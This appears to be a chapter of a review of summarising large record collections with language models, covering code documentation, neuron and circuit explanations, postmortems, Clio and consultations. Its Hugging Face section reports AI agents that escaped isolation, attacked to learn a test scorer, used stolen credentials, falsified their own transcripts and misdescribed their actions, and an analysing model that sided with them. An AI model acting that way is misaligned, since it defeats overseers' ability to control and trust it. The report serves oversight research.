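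This test can detect both false and missing statements, since either can make the new code fail. However, it works only for functions, because an architecture has no comparable set of tests. Even single functions are hard to describe fully, so gaps can appear before the descriptions are merged. The method in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) produced accurate and complete documentation for 53.4 percent of the functions tested.

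### Contradictions between documents

A system that documents components one at a time may describe the login service differently on its own page and on the billing page, written hundreds of model calls later. Bae and colleagues had a model compare pairs of documents for components that depend on each other. It found contradictions in an average of 13 percent of the pairs from existing systems.

MemDocAgent reduced these contradictions by about three quarters. It uses the dependency graph to document each component after the ones it depends on, each module after its components, and the repository last. It saves finished documents in a shared memory. Before the agent saves a new one, it splits the draft into single claims, and a smaller model checks whether they contradict the saved documents for related components. The agent can then revise the draft up to twice. About 64 percent of components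 passed this check on the first attempt.

Documents can agree with each other and still be wrong. If the saved page for the login service contains an error, a correct draft about billing may conflict with it, and the agent may change the draft to match. To reduce this risk, the system compares drafts only with documents that scored well in their own checks, but part of that score is the agent's evaluation of its own work.

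Truthfulness also varied between levels. With Qwen3-Coder, the weaker model, it fell from 0.962 for components to 0.902 for modules and 0.883 for whole repositories. With GPT-5-mini, it fell from 0.974 for components to 0.924 for modules, then rose to 0.959 for whole repositories.

Removing the contradiction check lowered Qwen3-Coder's overall truthfulness from 0.916 to 0.781. Removing the shared memory or the agent's reasoning step had about the same effect, so the check's individual contribution is unclear.

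### Top-down and bottom-up synthesis

*Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) documents agent harnesses, the programs that build a model's prompts, run its tools and track its state. It organizes the documentation by what the harness does at each stage instead of by file. The documentation has a system overview, a page for each stage, and entries that point to the code.

The system builds the handbook top-down when it has a reliable outline of the stages. For Terminus-2, a harness with six source files, a model assigned functions to stages and could revise the outline while doing so. It then wrote the overview, followed by the stage pages and then the function entries. This order avoids repeated compression because the overview doesn't depend on summaries of the entries, but the overview's quality depends on the outline.

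For Codex, a much larger harness with 2,267 files, the system had no outline and worked bottom-up. A model wrote a short description of each file, inferred the stages from these descriptions and the call graph, and summarized upward until it reached the overview. This method doesn't require knowing the stages in advance, but a detail missing from a file's description is likely to be missing from every page above it.

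Both versions also list values that one stage stores and another uses later. One stage can affect another through such a value without either calling the other, so a call graph alone would miss the connection. In the bottom-up version, a model proposes this list from the stage summaries and descriptions of data files, so an earlier omission can hide the connection here too.

### Facts that the model cannot change

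In the Harness Handbook, a parser extracts file paths, function names, locations and calls without using a language model. The model may explain these facts but can't change them. If the parser can't identify the target of a call, the program logs the call as unresolved.

Each entry also contains a pointer to its source code, and the program checks that the code there still matches what it stored when the model wrote the entry. If the program can't confirm the match, it freezes the entry, and agents can't use it to find code until the system refreshes it. For example, if a programmer changes how the billing service checks permissions and the system can't update the entry, the freeze keeps the old description from sending an agent to the wrong place. This check catches descriptions that have become outdated, but it wouldn't catch one that was wrong from the start, because the code would still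 match.

To test the handbook, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30 change requests for each harness and had it plan the edits with and without the handbook. Three LLM judges compared the plans and declared a tie when the scores were close. On Codex, the handbook plans won 38.3 percent of comparisons and the plans made without it won 28.3 percent. On Terminus-2, the figures were 45.6 and 26.7 percent. The handbook plans also used 9 to 13 percent fewer tokens.

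The plans made with the handbook also matched reference plans more closely, but other models had written those references. On Codex, F1 for finding the right files rose from 46.6 to 61.8 against Opus 4.8's plans and from 47.3 to 52.3 against GPT-5.5's. The handbook probably helps, though the test measured only the plans, not whether the finished edits worked. We also can't tell from this test which direction of synthesis is better, because the two harnesses differ in size and language.

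### What wrong documentation costs

The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes an early experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation significantly hindered models' understanding of code, while missing or incomplete documentation had little effect. The survey attributes this to models relying mainly on the code. If so, missing documentation would still matter to someone who reads only an overview, because they can't fill the gaps from the code.

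Later results are mixed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Mohammadi and others of how coding agents follow written standards. The agents chose the better implementation in every decision when the standard agreed with the code, in 33 percent of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when the standard recommended a worse practice.

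Mehtiyev and colleagues studied instructions that had been correct until someone moved the files. In 732 runs, agents fixed small bugs in projects whose instructions contained an outdated line, a corrected line or neither. One outdated line gave a test command for a folder that had moved, and the agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but it often appeared to succeed because of how the agents had set it up.

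The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls with the outdated command than with the correct one, an increase of a third. It needed just as many when the line was deleted, because it had to work out how to run the tests. No agent corrected the instruction file, so later agents would face the same problem.

The harm was small partly because a wrong path soon fails. But a false statement about the architecture may not produce any error. For example, an agent that relies on a nonexistent second permission check could weaken the first one and still pass every test.

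### Marking claims as confirmed or inferred

*Reversa* (Macedo and Costa, 2026) describes a system designed to turn old software into specifications for coding agents and to make the claims in them easier to question. Separate agents map the code, extract its rules, write the specifications and review them. They mark each claim as confirmed if the code or another verifiable document directly supports it, or as inferred if it rests on patterns such as names. Anything they can't determine safely becomes a gap for a person to resolve. The reviewing agent rechecks weak claims against the code, and the specifications cite the evidence.

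Under this system, the claim "The billing service checks permissions independently" would need a reference to code that performs the check. Without such code, the agents should mark it as inferred or record a gap.

Macedo and Costa tried Reversa on a small COBOL cash-machine program written for teaching. Reversa produced 517 claims and marked 490 as confirmed, 24 as inferred and 3 as gaps. They count an inferred claim as half a confirmed one, which gives a confidence index of (490 + 12) ÷ 517, or 97.1 percent. A false claim marked as confirmed would raise this index. Macedo and Costa point out that the index doesn't measure accuracy, because the system assigned the labels itself and no outside expert checked them.

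The project also recorded ten broader gaps, and people made decisions that resolved five of them, including all three critical ones. The team had completed 9 of the 11 tasks for rebuilding the program in another language, Go, but had not finished checking that the new version behaved like the old one. An overview made from these specifications would also need to keep the labels, because a model could drop the word "inferred" as easily as any other qualifier.

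## From explained features to a description of a neural network

Reversa's agents could check their claims against COBOL code, which people wrote and can read. A neural network has no comparable text, only millions or billions of numbers that a training program adjusted, with no names or comments to explain them. A person or a model has to decide what the network's parts are and explain each one before anyone can combine the explanations.

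### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A neuron is the simplest part to explain. For each token that a language model processes, each neuron produces a number called its activity. One neuron might be active mainly on the names of places in Texas, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train another program to convert the neurons' activity into a larger set of units that are easier to describe. They call these units features, and many researchers also call neurons features.

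A circuit is a set of components that work together on one task, such as naming a state's capital. An attribution graph maps the features that contribute to a single output, such as the answer "Austin" to the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It can contain hundreds of features, which researchers sort into groups called supernodes. According to Patel and colleagues, fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

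### Scoring a description by prediction

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later projects have adopted. One model, the explainer, receives passages that show where a neuron was active and writes a short description of the neuron. Another model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description didn't help.

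In this made-up example, the neuron responds to places in Texas.

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "US cities" | Predicted from "places in Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Texas | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Boston | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.00 | 0.99 |

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the same project, reports that GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its explanation after testing them.

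A description can also predict a neuron's activity without showing what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations by checking whether each neuron was active on all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether changing its activity changed how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the stated concepts.

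Explainers have improved since then, but they still make mistakes that a reader could not guess from the label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents agents that test each label on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agents' tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

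They report that a revised label ranked above the original for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on which model wrote the labels. The agents made up to four revisions of each label, which weakens this as evidence that revision improves labels. If the original and four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80 percent of the time. Some features had no single good label. One feature responded to code and equations as well as to technical scientific writing, and the agents reported both descriptions instead of choosing one.

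### Attribution profiles in ADAG

Explainers usually work from the text around the point where a feature is most active. Arora and colleagues tested whether that is enough by measuring how much of a neuron's activity came from the preceding eight tokens, using 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Those tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. They explained less and less of it in later layers, so an explainer that works from nearby words may miss the cause of a neuron's activity.

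ADAG, their program for describing attribution graphs, therefore measures where a feature's activity comes from and what it leads to. The result is an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. One list gives the share of the feature's activity that came from each earlier token. The other gives the feature's effect on each likely next word:

contribution = activity × change in the word's score per unit of activity

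If a feature has an activity of 4 and each unit raises the score of "Austin" by 0.5, its contribution to "Austin" is 2.

The program then groups features with similar profiles. For each prompt, it compares the features' input lists to get a similarity a and their output lists to get a similarity b. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab ÷ (a + b). If two features respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have different effects (b = 0.1), their combined similarity is only 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the combined similarity is zero.

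A group that contains opposing features is hard to describe. If half the features promote "Austin" and half suppress it, the average effect could be close to zero. With ADAG's method, at most 0.1 percent of feature pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23 percent for simpler clustering methods. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand.

A language model writes text only after the grouping is done. An explainer generates several descriptions of what activates each group and several of what the group promotes. A simulator scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring description of each kind.

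Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with human ones for eight groups that people had already selected for the Dallas question. An expert received the same examples as the explainer. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is best.

| Description | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which next words it promotes | 0.648 | 0.812 |

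The model did about as well as the expert on inputs and better on outputs. But the model's scores are from the best of 20 attempts at each description, and the comparison covered only eight groups. The simulator was also a language model, so it may work better with descriptions written by another model. For the group that promotes "Austin," the expert's description of the input scored 0.665, compared with 0.437 for the model's best attempt.

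### Testing the groups by switching them off

Stronger evidence for ADAG's labels comes from changing the network, which had the effects one would expect if the labels were right. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent as the answer to the Dallas question. When the researchers set the activity of the group labeled "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas," at 93.4 percent. Doing the same for a question about California changed the top answer from "Sacramento" to "California." Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent.

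ADAG also found useful groups for a prompt whose circuit nobody had worked out in advance. In the prompt, a user complains about the "ridiculous" advice they have received and asks in a hurry which of five leftover pills to take. Llama gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its responses. Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group raised that to 88 percent, although more of the responses were incoherent. Switching off the group that responds to the word "ridiculous" lowered it to 12 percent.

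In the last step of ADAG, Claude Opus 4.6 summarizes the two descriptions of each group in a label of a few words. The full output is a diagram with these labels, so a reader still has to work out the overall explanation. Some labels also lose a lot of information. In the pill experiment, one group is labeled "urgent medication reminders" in the results, but the researchers call it "medical pronouns" in their discussion and say it seems to be responsible for following instructions in general. A reader with only the first label would misunderstand what the group does.

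Addition was harder to explain with labeled groups. For 18 + 24, no single group changed the model's top answer when the researchers switched it off or doubled its activity. Switching off the "correct large addition" group had the largest effect, lowering the probability of 42 to 70 percent. Switching off most of the others left it above 90 percent. The group's label may be incomplete, since 18 + 24 is a small sum. The model seems to add by combining many partial rules, such as one for even sums and another for sums near 42, and a list of these rules doesn't explain how they produce the answer together.

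### Grouping from written descriptions

Patel and colleagues reversed the order of ADAG's main steps. A model first describes each feature, and GPT-5 mini then sorts the features into groups based on those descriptions. It creates the groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then merges, renames or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

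The method requires little computation partly because the sorting model uses only some of the available information. It receives the prompt and the network's top three predictions, but not each feature's position in the network or its effects on other features. The sorting step cannot correct a wrong description. The method therefore resembles hierarchical merging, while ADAG is closer to the software systems that keep a dependency graph.

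The automatic groups still compared well with human ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, an LLM judge read a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67 percent of the time for human groups and 81 to 83 percent for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In another test, the judge had to pick out passages that activate a group's features. It was right about 82 percent of the time for both kinds of group, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

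The method found the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 Dallas-type questions. Two of the three failures were real misses, and in the third the graph contained no feature for that step. Switching the groups off made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely, so the sorting model had found features that the network uses. This test was needed because the sorting model could have inferred from the prompt alone that there should be a group for Texas.

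The trial on 1,000 Wikipedia graphs had a much lower yield. GPT-5.4 rated every annotated graph on five criteria, such as whether it contained a hidden reasoning step, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features about rivers, although it did not mention water. The network continued with "Fork of the Flathead River," which suggests that it was already planning to name a river.

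Annotating all 1,000 graphs at 5 cents each would cost about $50, so two good leads may be worth the money. But the researchers do not report reading a sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so we can't tell how many interesting ones the rating model missed. Rejected graphs need checking too, as rejected studies do when screening for a systematic review.

Earlier research had found that language models can add by two parallel routes, one that calculates the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. On about 200 addition problems, the automatic labels were mostly names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens." Only 12 of 1,885 groups had a name that referred to a method of doing arithmetic.

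Those groups still scored well. The judge found the right feature in 87 percent of cases and the right passages in 70 percent. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything meaningful. A similar problem could affect any overview built from accurate labels. For example, an account of a company that correctly sorted every document into "invoices," "contracts" and "emails" would be coherent but explain very little about how the company works.

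### Agents that run their own experiments

If written descriptions leave out too much, one solution is to let an agent run experiments on the network. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that people had already explained. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one task, the network has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary."

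The agent received a list of components in advance and studied them one at a time. It could measure which tokens a head drew on, or replace a component's output with its output from a different prompt and see how the answer changed. It then revised its hypotheses and chose new experiments, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components using only the agent's written descriptions and evidence summaries, and could not run new experiments if it was unsure whether two heads did the same job.

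The researchers also tried a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step. Both systems matched the published explanations fairly well, and the agent had no consistent advantage. Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison leaves out a real strength of the agent, which is that it tested whether its explanations held for new prompts. This may be true, but if those tests improved the explanations, the improvement did not appear in the scores.

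The published explanations were also an imperfect standard. Earlier researchers labeled one head in the Mary and John circuit a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label might still be reasonable for the original prompts. But an agent that reported the head's mixed behavior would lose points, and an overview that repeated the published label would omit an important qualifier.

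Memorization is another problem. Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, but when the researchers asked what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the individual heads and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The Cochrane tests have a similar problem, because a model might remember a review's conclusion instead of deriving it from the studies.

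To test how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely fell until more than 70 percent of the results were shuffled, then dropped sharply. If Claude had been repeating the published answer from memory, the noise should have made little difference at any level. The high accuracy at moderate noise is harder to interpret, because Claude may have used its memory or recognized the pattern despite the noise.

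### Checking a grouping without a human answer

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads perform the same function, swapping their internal weights should barely change the network's predictions. They measured the effect of every such swap within a circuit and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with other heads.

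| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-step system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, so the written descriptions preserved some information about which heads work alike. The published groups still scored higher on most tasks. The systems did worst on the task about boxes, which had the largest circuit (64 heads). Larger circuits may be harder to group from descriptions, but this is only one example.

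Even the published groups scored far below 1. Either the heads don't fall into neat groups or swapping weights is a poor way to measure what the heads do. The scores for a single system also varied a lot between runs, so the researchers suggest using the test to pick the best of several groupings. They describe the test as a proof of concept.

### From one circuit to a whole model

An attribution graph covers one output, and ADAG's groups cover one set of similar prompts. A description of a whole network would have to cover everything the network can do, including tasks nobody has thought to test. It would also need to explain what the same feature does in different tasks. For example, ADAG labeled one group "capital city first token" based on questions about capitals, but the group's neurons may do something else when the network writes a poem.

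Errors in individual labels would accumulate. In Patel and colleagues' tests, an LLM judge matched a feature's evidence to its label about 80 percent of the time when given ten choices. Some failures may have been the judge's mistakes rather than wrong labels. But if one label in five were wrong, and the errors were independent, all three labels in a chain would be correct only about half the time. Grouping features can reduce this problem, because one wrong label has less influence in a group of ten.

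Current methods also leave much of the computation unexplained, even within one graph. On the questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues kept about 45 of the most influential features per graph, and their method grouped 60 percent of them. When they used raw neurons instead, it grouped only 22 percent. They instructed the model to leave out most features that respond to grammar or punctuation, which makes a graph easier to read. Some of the other ungrouped features may be noise, and others may do something important that has no simple name.

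Some omissions come from the way researchers build the graphs. ADAG traces how information passes through attention heads, but it treats the heads' selection of tokens as fixed. Its graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the question without showing why the heads drew on the tokens that carried it.

Bills and colleagues made an early attempt to organize explanations from an entire model. They converted each neuron explanation into an embedding, grouped similar explanations, and had GPT-4 label each group (quoted in Willison, 2023, *9th May 2023*). This method is close to how RAPTOR groups passages of text, and it can produce a list of topics that GPT-2's neurons seem to respond to. But most of the explanations had scored poorly, and grouping them by meaning could not show how the neurons affect one another.

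The amount of text is also a problem. Explaining GPT-2's neurons at ten words each would take about three million words, more than the two million in the 1,000-document example. A 2,000-word overview would have one word for every 154 neurons, and GPT-2 is far smaller than current models.

Such an overview also has no accepted test. The simulator checks one description at a time, and the swap test checks only how heads are grouped. Switching groups off one by one can miss computations like addition, where no single group determines the answer. A better test might give someone only the overview and have them predict what the network will do with new prompts, including when researchers switch off several groups at once. Bae and colleagues' rewriting test for software works on a similar principle, but it relies on a project's existing tests, and nobody has a list of everything people might ask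 a language model to do.

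## From audit findings and incident records to one account

Interpretability researchers have to write their own component documents before they can combine them, while investigators and auditors usually start with more records than they can read. Some of those records may be false, and an overview that faithfully summarizes a false record can still mislead its reader.

### The Hugging Face investigation

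The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tried to establish what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it.

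Most of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that together they were about as long as 10,000 novels. The labelers in the 2021 OpenAI experiment needed roughly 12 hours per book. At that rate, one person would take about 60 working years to read all the transcripts, and three people could have read about 0.1 percent of them in six days.

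The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed several levels of sub-agents, and the work used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. For each of twelve behaviors, such as taking part in the attack or trying to alert a human, the model read every transcript in pieces that fit its context window. It listed the relevant entries in each piece, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. Before writing up its conclusions, it also looked up parts of the original transcripts, which the model in plain hierarchical merging cannot do.

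### Errors in the analysis

Some of the errors were ordinary omissions and hallucinations. An agent that prepared an early draft of a figure missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials against Hugging Face and described its action misleadingly. The analysis agent did not clearly explain that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board," which was actually the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

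The second agent was a poor check on the first because it shared the same bias. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, because about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. This was less material than the investigators had started with, but still more than they could finish reading. They had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade automated security. Those searches were relevant to two of the seven questions the investigators had agreed to answer, on collaboration and concealment, although they had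 other evidence on both.

Some of the source records were false because agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. The first search for deception missed these entries. A later, dedicated search found them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, but still missed some, including those of the agent that set up the main message board. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have appeared in a summary as fact.

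The numbers also depended heavily on how the investigators defined a behavior. The final search found that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50 percent. For the charts of the agents' work, an analysis agent drew up 56 categories and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into them. The investigators merged two broad groups of categories after finding that the model could not reliably tell them apart. They did this work at the last minute and did not check exactly what context the model had received with each message.

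Claims that something rarely happened are the hardest to trust. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. These are easy to check, but checking them doesn't reveal cases the search missed. METR also reports that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but the finding relies on a model that tended to interpret the agents' behavior charitably, and METR warns that the searches could have missed much stronger examples.

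### How the investigators checked their work

In one of their most useful checks, the investigators tested whether they had the right documents. They drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had an agent search for the transcript in which each was written. On the second visit, they had 285 transcripts, and 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack. The agent found the transcripts for only three of those 15, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

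In response, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts. On the third visit, the agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely writer of six more. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the board. They needed the larger set to learn that agents had falsified entries and to work out the order of events in the large joint projects. An overview could have described each of the first 285 transcripts accurately and still omitted most of what happened.

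The investigators could test their timeline more precisely. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so a program estimated these from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When the investigators hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and had the program predict them, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst prediction was off by about nine hours. The test mostly covered stretches with many known times. OpenAI also provided the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

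No such test exists for an agent's motives. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but these were hard to interpret without the surrounding text, so the investigators often had to trust the agents' accounts. Readers of the public report can check even less, because OpenAI limited it to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report contained over 100.

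METR concludes that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. It also expects that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Albergotti reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation," and argues in the same column that using AI to oversee AI fell short in this case. Both judgments seem fair. Using the agents was much better than reading 0.1 percent of the text, but the six-day limit was a choice, and with more time the investigators could have read the searches they had already run.

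### Postmortems at Zalando

Companies also use models for more routine incident records. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes how Zalando, an online retailer, analyzed thousands of postmortems, the reports engineers write after an outage, to learn why its databases and other storage systems kept failing. A careful reader needs 15 to 20 minutes per postmortem. Google's NotebookLM, a tool for summarizing documents, cut this to about five minutes, but it hallucinated severely and lost context.

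Zalando then built its own pipeline. A model summarizes each postmortem under five headings, such as root causes and impact. It then identifies which storage technologies directly contributed to the incident and writes a digest of three to five sentences on the role of each. Finally, it receives all the digests for one technology in a single prompt and writes a one-page report on recurring patterns. Each fact in the report has therefore been condensed three times, and people can read the output of every step.

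Early versions used small models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and up to 40 percent of their output contained hallucinations. Stricter prompts lowered this to below 15 percent. Kolesnikov reports that hallucinations became negligible with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

The model also sometimes attributes a failure to a technology that the postmortem mentions but that played no part in it, and this kind of error has proved more persistent. One small model invented an incident involving DynamoDB, an Amazon database, because the name appeared in the title of a linked document. Kolesnikov reports that the rate of such errors is still about 10 percent even with Claude Sonnet 4, but does not specify what the percentage is measured against.

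The difference could be large. Suppose 200 postmortems mention DynamoDB, which contributed to 20 of the incidents. If the model identifies those 20 correctly but also blames DynamoDB in 10 percent of the other 180, then 18 of the 38 digests that blame it will be wrong. The most frequently mentioned technologies would get most of the false blame, so these errors would not cancel out in the final report.

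The sample report in Kolesnikov's article also shows how detail disappears. The sample digest explains that DynamoDB worked normally and that the fault was a mismatch between two versions of Amazon's software. The one-page report lists broader findings, such as insufficient testing and gaps in monitoring, and attributes them to "multiple incidents" or "some incidents" without giving counts.

During development, people compared every summary with the original postmortem. They now check a random 10 to 20 percent of the summaries and edit the final report. Two weaknesses remain. The model could not reliably extract figures such as financial losses or repair times, so Zalando takes these from a separate database. It also produced unacceptable analyses of incidents involving Zalando's own software, which public training data would barely cover.

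The reports still led to useful changes. They showed that failures involving Amazon's S3 storage consistently came from faulty configuration. Zalando then began checking configuration changes automatically, which Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25 percent of subsequent storage incidents. This is the company's own estimate, but it is better evidence than a high summary score, because the engineers acted on the overview and could see the result.

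### Clusters of conversations in Clio

Anthropic's Clio system combines records on a much larger scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used it to study how people use the chatbot Claude without staff reading the conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, and a program groups similar summaries. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Clio sorts these groups into broader ones, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of narrower ones.

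In the main test, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a list of topics, and Clio placed 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure how common each topic is. But the test doesn't show whether the descriptions of the groups are accurate, and real conversations often fit no single topic. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a summary may contain hallucinations and that a label may be too broad or not fit every conversation in its group.

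Clio can reveal facts that no single record contains. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff examined the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and removed them.

The same approach would miss a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a group. Clio also discards small groups from ordinary usage reports to protect privacy, but keeps them for safety work, where authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't prove a behavior is absent, and Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's groups alone.

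### Public consultations

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes Consult, a tool that a government team built to analyze these responses. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, and officials edit the list. A model then marks which themes appear in each response, and a dashboard shows how common each theme is. The overview is therefore mostly a table of counts, with links back to the responses.

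The largest test used a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. For each response, the F1 score measured how closely the tool's themes matched a reviewer's. If the tool marks themes A and B and the reviewer marks A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

Consult had already analyzed a consultation on cosmetic procedures, which the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) describes. It had also analyzed responses to the Independent Water Commission, for which the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the scores. The table also includes responses to the benefits consultation submitted through a campaign website.

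| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Benefits, main responses | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Benefits, campaign responses, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Benefits, campaign responses, second round | 0.86 | not measured |

The test's design favored Consult, which may be why the scores for the main benefits responses seem to show that it agrees with people better than they agree with each other. Reviewers saw Consult's themes and changed them if necessary, so they may have accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves. The comparison between two reviewers also includes both people's changes, while the comparison between a reviewer and Consult includes only one person's.

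If two reviewers each change a random 27 percent of the responses, each will match Consult exactly on 73 percent, but both will leave a response unchanged only 53 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). So they will agree with each other less than with Consult, even if Consult is no better than a person. In the actual test, reviewers left 73 percent of responses unchanged and two reviewers matched on 65 percent, so they often changed the same responses.

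The first round of campaign responses shows that the design doesn't guarantee a good result. The jump to 0.86 in the second round is hard to interpret, because a single reviewer checked each response and the themes may have changed between rounds. A blind test, in which reviewers don't see the tool's output first, would be more conclusive. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute tested a similar tool both ways.

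Reviewers of the main benefits responses added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their judgment Consult missed themes about three times as often as it added unnecessary ones. The mistakes had little effect on the ranking of common themes. Of the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5 percent of responses to a question, only four moved by more than two places.

The evidence is weaker for rare points, because this test excluded themes below 5 percent. Reviewers also marked 4.5 percent of responses, or about 3,200, as raising a point outside the list of themes. One of these responses might describe a serious side effect of the policy on a small group, which the table of counts would not show. According to the UK government's evaluation of the transport department's tool, the tool tries to address this by listing rare themes separately.

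### Comparing errors, review and cost

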